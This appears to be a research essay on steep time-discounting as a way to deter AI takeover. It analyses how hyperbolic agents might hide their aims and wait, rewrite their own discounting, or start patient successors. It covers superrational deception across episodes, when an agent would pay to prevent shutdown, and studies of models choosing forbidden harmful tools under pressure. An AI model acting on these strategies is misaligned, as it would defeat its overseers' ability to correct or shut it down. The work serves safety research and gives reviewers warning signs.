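The two steep curves look similar over the first hour, but the hyperbolic agent reverses its plan for any later reward between 1.01 and 1.62 units, and it gives far more weight to the distant future. That extra weight makes a hyperbolic curve a poor choice for deterring a slow takeover. The 35%-an-hour agent wouldn't wait a week for an Earth's worth of paperclips. A hyperbolic agent with the same half-life would value them at about 6 × 10²⁵ paperclips now, so it would hide its aims and wait. To make 10³⁰ paperclips a week away worth only one paperclip now, the designer would have to shorten the hyperbolic half-life to about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds.

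Procrastination wouldn't prevent the takeover. The hyperbolic agent delays only when a small immediate gain outweighs what it loses by waiting, and starting an hour late would reduce the takeover's present value by about 3 × 10²³ paperclips.

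## Checking what the agent does to its later selves and successors

A hyperbolic agent that can predict its own change of mind has a reason to prevent it. It might do this by changing its own goals, code or decision rule (self-modification). It would then no longer have the discount curve that its designer chose and tested. An exponential agent has no such reason to change its own curve, but it may build or start other agents with different curves.

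### Why foresight leads to rewriting

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that weights a reward $t$ days away by $1/(1+t)$. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units immediately and 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 units at 8 and the 30 units at 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, however, it will take the 16, because it will then value the 30 at only 15. If the agent foresees this, its expected value on Monday is 8. If it could rewrite itself to wait, that value would be 10, so it would give up as much as 2 units on Monday to make the change.

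In a well-known 2008 argument, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro held that a capable AI would protect its goals from change, because a later self with different goals would do less for the present ones. He allowed an exception when changing its goals would help the AI influence other agents. For example, it might give itself a visible dislike of giving in to blackmail so that nobody tries. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent with inconsistent discounting can have the same reason to change its goals, because it may want to influence its own later selves.

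Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a mathematical model of the choice. Each action in their model has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which policy (its rule for choosing actions) or utility function it will use at the next step. What the agent does with this power depends on how it evaluates the future:

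- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it gives itself one that awards the top score to everything. Steep discounting doesn't deter it, because the higher scores start immediately.
- An "ignorant" agent doesn't take into account that changing itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
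- A "realistic" agent predicts how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent later adopts performs as well as the original policy would have, judged by the original standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the agent won't choose to change its discounting.

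The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes exponential discounting, under which Tuesday's self ranks the options as Monday's self did, so a realistic agent leaves its later self unchanged. With hyperbolic discounting, a realistic agent changes its later self, because an unchanged Tuesday self will make the worse choice by Monday's weights.

### What the rewriting produces

The rewritten agent is not an impatient exponential discounter. Monday's self has no wish to discount every day by the same proportion. It wants Tuesday's self to keep using Monday's weights, and Miller and Yampolskiy show that it can arrange this by changing its discount function to

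$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where $m$ is the time since the rewrite. On Tuesday $m$ is 1, so the 16 units count as 8 and the 30 count as 10, and the agent waits. abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, had already noted that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its curve to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

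The flattening is fast. Suppose the agent measures time in hours and fixes the curve $1/(1+t)$ to the moment of the rewrite. Its continuous discount rate is the proportion by which the weight is falling at that moment:

$$-\frac{f'(t)}{f(t)} = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

This rate falls from 1 an hour at the start to 0.01 an hour after 99 hours. The agent's half-life is always one hour longer than the time since the rewrite. The table shows how this changes the amount the agent must receive in a week's time to give up one unit now, and how likely an immediate gamble must be to succeed before the agent prefers it to a certain prize in 24 hours.

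| Hours since the rewrite | Discount rate per hour | Half-life | Reward needed in a week | Lowest acceptable chance in a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 169 units | 4% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 hours | 18 units | 29% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 2.7 units | 81% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 6 weeks | 1.2 units | 98% |

Without the rewrite, the agent would give the answers in the top row at every age. The rewrite makes it less reckless and more willing to follow long plans as it ages. A designer who tests it on its first day sees an impatient agent, but six weeks later the same agent will work for a week to gain 20%.

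Even before the rewrite, a hyperbolic curve was too flat to deter the agent from a takeover with an enormous prize. The rewrite also makes slow plans with modest prizes attractive, and it ensures that the agent carries them out. If the procrastinating agent that Lamont and colleagues tested had fixed its curve at the first step, it would have put off the large reward only once and then pursued it.

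abramdemski, who was writing about people, also described another way to remove the inconsistency. The present self can accept that later selves will discount steeply, and adopt a constant rate that all of them share. Miller and Yampolskiy reject this for a rational agent. If it preferred its future preferences, they argue, those would already be its present preferences. Their argument is sound for an agent that always maximises its current discounted sum, though a designer could build one that defers to its later selves. abramdemski thought people accept their later preferences partly because forcing a later self to obey is so hard. An AI with write access to its own code may not have that difficulty.

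### Successors of an exponential agent

A successor is an agent that another agent builds, trains or starts. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* claims that an exponential discounter will keep its discount rate when it can modify itself, which agrees with the theorems above. But a commenter objected that an AI that writes other AIs would preserve its discounting only weakly, because it wouldn't care whether a successor discounted steeply as long as the successor did the right things in its first five minutes.

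Five minutes is too short for the 35%-an-hour agent, which places 96% of the weight after that point. But 99% of the weight falls within the first 11 hours, and all but 0.003% within the first day. This agent will therefore hand its work to a successor that will make paperclips for a day and then pursue some other goal forever, if the successor is more than about 0.003% more productive during that day. If the successor would abandon paperclips after three hours, it would have to be 38% more productive until then.

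The agent's impatience discourages it from building successors. If it has to stop work for an hour to build one, the successor must be at least 54% more productive to be worthwhile, and if it has to stop for a day, about 31,000 times as productive. But starting an existing model takes seconds, and that model may be patient. A patient successor with its own long-term goals might behave perfectly for the first day to avoid being shut down, and the impatient agent that started it would not object.

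Imperfect agents can also drift away from their original goals by changing themselves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the model of Everitt and colleagues to an agent whose choices may fall short of the best discounted value by up to $\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the expected loss of future value at step $t$, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as about

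$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ reduces the value calculated at the start by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so an agent that tolerates small mistakes now may accept a change that does enormous damage later. If the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.1% of the largest possible value, an agent that discounts by 35% an hour can lose everything after 16 hours. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 an hour reaches that point after about 29 days. Both times are about ten half-lives.

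These are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human corrects it. They also find that an agent whose beliefs, goals or discounting are slightly wrong doesn't get worse over time in this way if it always chooses the best action according to them. They note that the drift doesn't matter to anyone who values the future as little as the agent does. It matters a great deal to a designer who uses steep discounting as a safety measure, because the designer cares about next month. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise warns that an agent's incentive to preserve its reward function doesn't guarantee that it will, and reports simulations in which the agent fails to preserve it.

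Indifference to later selves can also make an agent easier to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its utility function. The 35%-an-hour agent may resist an immediate correction, but it has little reason to resist a correction due in 24 hours or a shutdown tomorrow. A designer who plans to lengthen the half-life gradually should therefore schedule each change at least a day ahead.

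### Acting patiently without any rewriting

An agent might also act patiently even though its discounting stays as the designer set it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post about agents that care only about the present, describes a button that adds 1 unit of reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that values only its reward in the current episode seems bound to press it, since the loss will, in effect, fall on somebody else.

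But the agent in each episode also had a predecessor that faced the same button and reasoned in nearly the same way. If the agent decides to press, it can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with $1 - 10 = -9$. If it decides not to press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and it gets 0, so refraining looks better. The post calls this reasoning superrationality. The selves in different episodes, or time-slices, act like a single patient agent although none of them values the future.

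The similarity between the agent and its predecessor needn't be close. Suppose deciding to press adds $d$ to the agent's estimate of the probability that its predecessor pressed. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10d$ more than refraining, so the agent refrains whenever $d$ is above 0.1. The argument works only if the agent treats its choice as evidence about its predecessor's choice. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, the agent should press, because nothing it does now can change the previous episode.

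Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. In another version, pressing takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in will refrain from pressing if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. It doesn't need to cooperate with anyone to do so, because it may lose the 10 units itself.

This matters for aphyer's proposal to make AIs impatient during testing so that those with the wrong goals reveal themselves. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that a time-slice might keep up a deception because it owes its present form to predecessors that did the same. If they had revealed themselves, training would have altered the agent. The argument is weaker here than with the button, because it works only if the present agent values having come into existence, and an agent that cares only about today's paperclips may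 not. aphyer had listed "acausal negotiation with future selves" among the risks of the proposal but did not work it out.

*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a "dumb decision theory" as a remedy. An agent that follows it would always defect against its copies, break deals with its other time-slices and never doubt which step it is in. It would also never become or build an agent without these traits. Causal decision theory meets some of these requirements but not the last. Cooperative agents do better in many such problems, and a causal reasoner that notices this has a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate. One commenter thought that guaranteeing the whole list would be about as hard as giving the agent good goals.

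Another commenter was more hopeful about current training methods. They thought that rewarding individual actions should teach an agent to press the button, while selecting among whole policies could favour collusion between episodes. But they doubted that training could prevent an agent from rewriting itself, because an agent that reasons at length seems likely to end up acting on long-term values. A post on Redwood Research's blog, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), describes a related danger, in which competitors, or an AI that has already taken over, could promise to reward an agent retroactively for helping them. According to the post, agents trained only on local rewards are worryingly likely to respond to such offers.

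### Why rewriting may not happen

An agent can want to prevent its reversals only if it foresees them. A naive agent doesn't, although a capable one with access to its own records may notice how often it has abandoned its plans. Even then, a hyperbolic agent may postpone the rewrite if it takes effort now and the benefits come later.

Miller and Yampolskiy list further reasons why an agent might not rewrite its utility function. The designers may have blocked access to it, or the agent may dislike changing itself. An agent in a race for resources may not want to spare even the nanoseconds that the change would take. An agent under human control may also wait, to hide that it can modify itself. A reviewer who sees no rewriting therefore has only weak evidence that the agent doesn't want to do it.

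An agent without access to its code could still bind its later self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or restrict that self's information, so that the weakened self finds it safest to follow the old plan. This could easily go wrong in a situation the earlier self didn't foresee. In their milder human example, someone who wants to be sure of cleaning a room tomorrow promises a roommate $1,000 if the room stays dirty.

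The selves can also bargain despite their different preferences. On Tuesday, the agent values 16 units that day only 1 unit more than 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday, it could deposit 1.1 units with a third party, which would return them on Tuesday only if the agent agreed to wait. After discounting, Monday's self loses about 0.55 units on the deposit and gains 2 from the wait. If no one can enforce the deal, the agent can still plan around its later choices, but it can miss some value this way, as in the gym example, so it would still give something up for a way to rewrite itself.

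Rewriting also requires a reliable clock. Miller and Yampolskiy raise this problem for an AI travelling near the speed of light, where clocks diverge, but it can also occur on ordinary servers. Suppose an agent fixes its discount curve and then starts a copy whose timer begins at zero. The original may accept 2.7 units in a week in place of one unit now, while the copy would require 169. The two will then disagree about the same plan, even though they run the same code.

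### Signs for a reviewer

- **Growing patience.** Offer the agent the same choice at different ages, such as one unit now or three units in a week. An agent with an unchanged curve gives the same answer each time if its circumstances are the same. An agent that has fixed the curve $1/(1+t)$ starts to wait after about 83 hours. Learning, or a lower risk of shutdown, can also make an agent look more patient, so the reviewer should hold both constant.
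- **Interest in its own settings.** The agent asks for write access to its reward, planner or clock, or proposes code that measures time from a fixed date instead of from the present.
- **Commitments against itself.** It sets up deposits, penalties or contracts that take effect if it changes its mind, or it deletes options, memory or permissions that a later self would use.
- **Successors with different discounting.** Check every agent it starts, including copies of existing models, and test them over periods much longer than the parent's half-life. The parent's own tests are likely to cover only the first few hours.
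- **Unexplained restraint.** The agent turns down a small immediate gain whose only cost arrives many half-lives later. The button makes a convenient test if the reviewer really does carry the penalty over to the next episode.
- **Reasoning about other time-slices.** Its written reasoning refers to what earlier or later versions would do in its place, or to doubt about which episode it is in.

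## Measuring impatience in trained language models

The calculations in the earlier sections start from a known discount function, but the language models behind most current AI agents don't come with one. Developers train these models to predict text and then reward them for useful answers and actions, and any time preference they develop is a by-product. Applying the earlier checks to a language model therefore requires measuring its impatience first.

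The word can refer to any of these:

- a training reward that pays less for slow success than for fast success
- a trained model's preference for a smaller early reward over a larger late one
- a change in the model's behaviour when its instructions mention a deadline

A model can show one sign of impatience without the others. A model rewarded for short answers during training may still advise a saver to wait five years, and an agent with no time preference will hurry if its work becomes worthless at midnight.

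### The standard test

Most studies copy a method that economists use on people. They offer the model many choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, then find the discount rate that best explains its choices.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models in this way. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. For the one-year wait, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. They asked every question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the repetitions, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

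A consistent model has a cut-off, the smallest later payment it will wait for. If it discounts by 5% a year, it takes $100 now over $105 in a year, but waits for $106. Fish and colleagues tried every yearly rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 points and picked the one whose cut-offs lay closest to the model's answers. The reliability score is one minus the remaining distance. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, but one that always waited, regardless of the amounts, would score a perfect 1 with a rate of 0%. To catch this, the researchers also told the models what interest rate the user wanted and checked whether their choices followed it. All 15 models that took this second test chose correctly at least 94% of the time.

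The estimated discount rates ranged from 3.8% a year for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates imply half-lives of roughly 6 to 18 years, at least 30,000 times that of the agent that discounts at 35% an hour. All but one of the models had a reliability score of at least 0.80. If the answers reflect how these models value rewards in general, none of them discounts steeply enough for the discounting to deter it from anything.

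The test could not have measured steep discounting, though. The agent that discounts by 35% an hour would take the $100 every time, and its fitted rate would be 20% a year, the highest on the test's list. A test for steep discounting should offer much shorter waits and much larger premiums. This agent would give up $100 now only if offered at least about $154 an hour later.

### Other tests, other answers

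Fish and colleagues tested six models with 36 different names for the user, and the answers barely changed with the name. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the estimated rates. The language of the questions seems to matter more than the user's name. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that an earlier GPT model was more patient when questioned in languages that mark the future only weakly, such as German, where it is normal to say "I go tomorrow".

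*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports much less orderly behaviour. It offered later rewards of about $25, $55 or $85 and estimated how often each model chose to wait at a given delay and premium. A discounter should wait more often as the premium grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, didn't follow this pattern. The two tests used different sums and wording, so it is hard to tell what caused the disagreement. Asking a model to choose on behalf of a user may prompt it to calculate the interest.

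In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question survey that psychologists use on people. Researchers use the answers to estimate $k$ in the hyperbolic discount curve $1/(1+kt)$, with $t$ in days. The models' $k$ was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for a human control group. A reward loses half its value after $1/k$ days, which is about 77 days for the people and more than 200 for the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient, which would be surprising if the models had settled preferences.

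*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions can change a model's patience. The study gave 12 models lists of eight choices between a few cents soon and a few cents later, and asked for the number of the first question at which the model would wait. It told the models to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others. The largest shift the method could register was from a discount factor of 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it, and GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and one of Google's models gave the same answer every time, while the answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied so widely that the paper compares these two models to random number generators.

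We again need a step length to interpret the discount factors. If they apply to a four-week wait, as in the study's example of choosing between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks, they correspond to half-lives of about six weeks and one year. All the models in *EconEvals* would be more patient than either half-life implies.

### Why money is a poor substitute for reward

Even consistent answers about money may reveal little about impatience. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should prefer $106 in a year to $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $100 to spend today and repay $105 out of the $106. The rates that Fish and colleagues measured look like ordinary interest rates, so a model may simply be applying what it learned about finance in training.

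A model that chooses sooner payments may also be imitating the people who wrote its training text, or playing a part. The two models that followed Mazyaki and colleagues' instructions became more patient when told to answer as a finance minister, and favoured sooner payments when told to imagine living through a national disaster. Taking cash early is sensible in a disaster, so the second result needn't show impatience either.

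The reasons that models give also mix impatience with doubt. In one of 20 trials, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. It mentioned possible emergencies, the risk that the payer would default, and the bother of keeping track of a future payment. A perfectly patient agent could give all of these reasons. (A model's explanation may not describe what actually produced its choice, but here it doesn't even claim a pure time preference.)

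The payments in these tests were hypothetical, so a model's choices between them may not predict how it acts. An agent that favours waiting when asked about a user's savings may still rush its own work if training rewarded it for finishing quickly.

### Whether models discount hyperbolically

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the discount weight for that delay was one half. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola also tended to fit better for more capable models. If this is right, capable models are likely to make plans that they later reverse.

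The comparison left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. *Utility Engineering* takes the hyperbolic shape of the remaining curves to mean that these models give considerable weight to the future, but that weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with a half-life of 1.6 hours gives a reward a week away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

Fish and colleagues suggest another explanation for high rates at short delays. Any wait may have a fixed cost, such as the trouble of collecting the money later. Their figures for GPT-4o allow a rough check. The middle column below assumes a constant rate of 5.3% a year and a fixed cost of 62 cents for any wait. The last column uses a hyperbola fitted to the one-month figure.

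| Wait | GPT-4o's measured yearly rate | Constant rate plus 62 cents | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 6 months | 6.4% | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| 5 years | 6.0% | 5.4% | 9.9% |

The fixed-cost model fits far better than the hyperbola, although it has two adjustable numbers instead of one. It doesn't obviously explain the result in *Utility Engineering*, where the sum was $1,000 and a fixed cost of 62 cents would have raised the one-month rate only to about 6%. To explain that result, the cost would have to grow with the sum. GPT-4o therefore looks hyperbolic on one questionnaire and nearly exponential on another. Repeating both questionnaires with sums from $10 to $100,000 would show how much of the curve comes from a fixed cost. Offering the same two payments, each delayed by another year, would test directly for preference reversals.

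### Changing the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to find where a time preference is located in a model and to change it there. They worked on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba that passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. They copied activations from one prompt's run into another's to see which ones changed the model's choice, and compared the results with those of methods that need less computation. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. A simple classifier given the activations at layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term prompts 99.2% of the time.

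To shift the preference, they found a direction in the activations that separates short-term from long-term prompts, and added a multiple of it while the model was answering. At layer 22, a strong push toward the long term raised the odds of the long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. A model that would otherwise choose that answer half the time would choose it 77% of the time. Pushing toward the short term made the model's open-ended answers sound more like emergency triage. A slightly stronger push in either direction made the text worse.

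This is better evidence than a questionnaire that something inside the model affects its choices about time. But it comes from one small model and mostly from one kind of financial question, and the researchers describe the steering results as suggestive. The same layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. Nobody has yet shown that a model pushed towards short-term answers also takes more dangerous actions.

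### Deadlines and harmful short cuts

Agent tests usually apply time pressure by stating a deadline, which is different from changing a discount rate. Suppose the safe method takes 24 hours and the deadline is in one hour. A perfectly patient agent will try any harmless short cut with some chance of success, because the safe method would miss the deadline. The 35%-an-hour agent would try nearly any short cut even without a deadline, since it accepts very low chances of success to avoid a day's wait. A test can distinguish the two agents by moving the deadline to two days from now, because the patient agent will then go back to the safe method while the steep discounter will still try the short cut.

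A model also has to understand the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some prompts, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the $20,000 could come in time. Qwen3-4B then chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options, although its preference was stable without a deadline. Only leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A small model that ignores a safe option under time pressure may simply have misread the deadline.

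*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under pressure on a much larger scale, placing 12 models in 979 simulated work scenarios involving cybersecurity, dangerous biology, dangerous chemistry and AI self-replication. Each scenario offered a safe tool and a harmful one, with instructions that forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The researchers sent up to 12 increasingly insistent messages. They ran each scenario once for each of six kinds of pressure, including time, money and threats to the agent's survival.

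Without pressure, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. With pressure, they used it in 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 99% of cases, the models said when asked directly that the harmful tool wasn't allowed. Many of the harmful choices came immediately after a message, which suggests the pressure had some effect.

But the test can't measure impatience, because the safe tool never works. Every call to it returns an error, and the model learns that it didn't cause the error. The model therefore chooses between finishing the job harmfully and not finishing it. If it values only finishing, it should use the harmful tool at any discount factor, including 1. In a test of impatience, the safe tool would work after a delay.

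The time messages also vary more than the deadline. As the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the stated losses from delay grow, supervisors ask for progress more often, and the messages come from more senior people. All six kinds of pressure increased harmful choices, so there is no sign that time pressure has a special effect.

Repetition also complicates the comparison, because a model under pressure gets up to 13 rounds to use the harmful tool, while the baseline has only one. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the tool in 3.7% of baseline scenarios. If it had the same independent chance in every round, it would use the tool in 39% of scenarios over 13 rounds. Under pressure it did so in 77.8%, so repetition alone doesn't explain its behaviour. For o3, the same calculation gives 25%, more than twice the 10.5% observed. A baseline with twelve neutral reminders would be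 a better control than one with no messages.

Five models appear in both *EconEvals* and *PropensityBench*, which allows a crude comparison of measured impatience with harmful choices.

| Model | Yearly discount rate | Harmful tool, no pressure | Harmful tool, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 36.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 37.1% | 79.0% |
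| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 3.6% | 12.2% |

The correlation between the discount rate and harmful choices under full pressure is about −0.1, so the less patient models were no more likely to use the harmful tool. This is very weak evidence against a link, because the sample was only five models from three developers and both tests have faults, but it does mean a questionnaire about money can't replace a test of behaviour.

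Real incidents also need careful interpretation, because reckless behaviour doesn't always come from impatience. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was plainly reckless, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent can pursue that goal patiently and with great effort.

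### Rewards for speed

Developers can make a model answer faster by rewarding long answers less. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the simplest method treats each token as a time step. With ordinary discounting, a correct answer after $n$ tokens could receive a reward of $\gamma^n$. With a length penalty, it could receive $1 - \lambda n$, and the penalty would also apply to wrong answers.

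Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9999 per token, giving a half-life of about 6,900 tokens. A check that takes 2,000 tokens reduces the reward by 18%, so it has to multiply the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.22 to be worthwhile. A model that is already right 90% of the time gains nothing by checking, even if the check catches every mistake. A length penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.0001 subtracts 0.2 from the reward for the same check, so the chance has to rise by 20 percentage points, and the model again has no reason to check.

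Discounting and a length penalty affect hard problems differently. Suppose a problem takes 8,000 tokens and the model has an even chance of solving it. Under discounting, the expected reward for an attempt is 0.22, so the model should try. Under the length penalty, it is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so giving up at once is better. A length penalty can therefore teach a model to abandon difficult work or to guess, while discounting only teaches it to finish sooner.

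Neither reward necessarily makes a model give less weight to what happens next week. A program that runs overnight may use only a handful of the model's tokens, while a minute of careful thought uses thousands. Damage that appears after the training episode ends doesn't affect the reward, whatever the discount factor. A speed reward could still encourage skipped tests, unread warnings and other risky shortcuts to save tokens. To test this, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model trained with and without the speed reward. The studies above compare finished models that differ in many other ways.

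### An experiment that would test the link

No published experiment seems to vary the discounting used to train a language-model agent and then count its risky shortcuts. The design suggested earlier for small agents, which varies the discount factor and counts harms without discounting them, would be a starting point. An experiment on a language model also needs to measure time independently of the model's output.

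Researchers could build a simulated workplace in which every action takes a stated number of hours, and multiply the final reward by a discount factor once for each hour that has passed. They would train copies of one model with hourly factors of 1, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.90, and keep everything else the same. A suitable task would be the earlier choice between a safe path that takes 24 hours and a short cut that takes one hour but causes damage later.

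The copies with discount factors of 1 and 0.99 should learn the safe path, and the copy with 0.90 should learn the short cut. The copy with 0.96 is the most informative, because it should take the short cut only if its reward ignores the damage. Training it once with the damage counted in the reward and once without would show whether the model takes delayed harm into account.

So far this tests only whether the model learns what its training rewards. In the important test, researchers give the model new jobs, with different tools and a different kind of damage, and tell it nothing about discounting. Some short cuts should break an explicit rule and others should merely be unwise, since a model may obey rules and still be careless. Researchers would need about 200 independent jobs per copy to distinguish a 10% rate of short cuts from a 20% rate. They would also need several training runs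 for each factor, because two runs with the same settings can produce different habits.

Each copy should answer the money questionnaire before and after training. If shortcuts become more common but the answers about money stay the same, the questionnaire doesn't work as a safety check. If only the answers change, the model has learned only to talk impatiently. A copy trained with a length penalty would show whether saving tokens has the same effect as saving simulated hours. Runs with a two-day deadline would show whether the impatient copies still hurry when they have plenty of time.

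A cheaper pilot could use the steering method of Rios-Sialer and colleagues. Researchers could steer an existing model towards short-term answers and give it the same jobs. They should also steer it equally strongly in random directions, because disrupting a model's activations may cause dangerous mistakes unrelated to time. The pilot would need a more capable model than Qwen3-4B, which could not reliably tell whether a payment would arrive before a deadline.

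## Comparing the hazards of patient and impatient agents

Shortening an agent's discounting half-life gives it less reason to take over slowly and more reason to cause damage quickly. Both effects depend on the half-life, so a designer can compare them at different values and see where one starts to outweigh the other.

### What a patient agent will pay to affect its shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design a capable agent that shuts down when humans press a button, does not try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard, the third of which concerns patience.

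The first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent with a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, whichever it prefers, when trying requires no sacrifice. The second shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before shutting down, either early or late. It always prefers more facts when the shutdown date is the same. Of the 36 ways to pair an early shutdown with a late one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

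Interfering with a button normally does cost something, if only time the agent could have spent on its task. The third theorem says that a patient agent will pay. Suppose the agent would give up $e$ units of utility now to gain $ke$ units later, and would refuse $e$ extra units now if they cost it $le$ units later. Then at least one of these is true:

- It would rather give up $e$ units now and gain $ke$ later than carry on as normal and have humans shut it down before the later date.
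- It would rather carry on as normal until that shutdown than take $e$ extra units now, keep running and lose $le$ later.

An agent of the first kind will pay to prevent its shutdown, and an agent of the second kind will pay to cause it.

The proof compares shutdown with carrying on as normal. If the agent prefers to carry on, it likes giving up $e$ now for $ke$ later even more, so it also prefers that trade to shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, it will forgo an extra $e$ units now to be shut down, because it ranks carrying on above getting those units. If it is indifferent, both statements hold. The argument assumes that the agent can compare every pair of prospects and ranks them all consistently. It also assumes that the ranking doesn't change with the other options available and depends only on the utility at each step and the date of shutdown.

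For an exponential discounter, $k$ and $l$ only have to exceed $\gamma^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps between the two dates. The agent that discounts by 35% an hour would give up as much as 65 units now to gain 100 units an hour later, but at most 0.003 units to gain 100 a day later. An agent that discounts by 1% an hour would give up as much as 99 units for the gain an hour later and 79 for the gain a day later.

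Thornley suggests that a useful agent should at least prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 facts at the first. Such an agent will forgo 50 facts to prevent a shutdown between the two steps. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour meets this standard if a step lasts an hour, because it values the 101 later facts as much as about 66 immediate ones. If a step lasts a day, it fails the standard because it values them at only 0.003 of an immediate fact.

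The theorem doesn't show that every patient agent will resist shutdown, since some would seek it. It also doesn't establish how much an agent would actually have to give up to interfere with the button. Thornley thinks training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward is promising, but warns that any degree of impatience will make an agent either less useful or less willing to leave the button alone. The approach works only if humans can ensure that interfering would actually require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

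Saklakov's takeover model gives a figure for that willingness. If humans shut the agent down with probability $p$ at each step, the most it will pay to remove their control, on top of the step's reward that it forgoes, is

$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

measured in steps of reward. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, an agent with a factor of 0.99 will pay almost 49. Facing a 35% risk every hour, it will pay 96 hours' reward, while the 35%-an-hour agent will pay only 0.13 of an hour's reward, or about eight minutes' worth. If the takeover takes a minute instead of an hour, the impatient agent will pay about 69 minutes' worth.

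Engineers could also train an agent to dislike touching the button. Thornley objects that nobody could be confident that the dislike was strong or general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the people who press it, build a decoy, or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Impatience helps with strength, because the 35%-an-hour agent loses at most 2.86 units through shutdown, so a dislike worth three units is enough. Impatience also makes a long search for new methods unattractive, but it doesn't deter the agent from using a quick method that the training missed.

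### Why a medium half-life can be the worst

According to an answer in a forum discussion of time-limited agents, a very long horizon is best if an AI has good goals. As the horizon shrinks, the AI "willingly destroys lots of resources" for short-term gain. Once the horizon is short enough, the AI can't do much damage and becomes fairly easy to control. How short it must be depends heavily on the AI's capabilities, and the answer suggests that even a few seconds could be risky for a very capable system.

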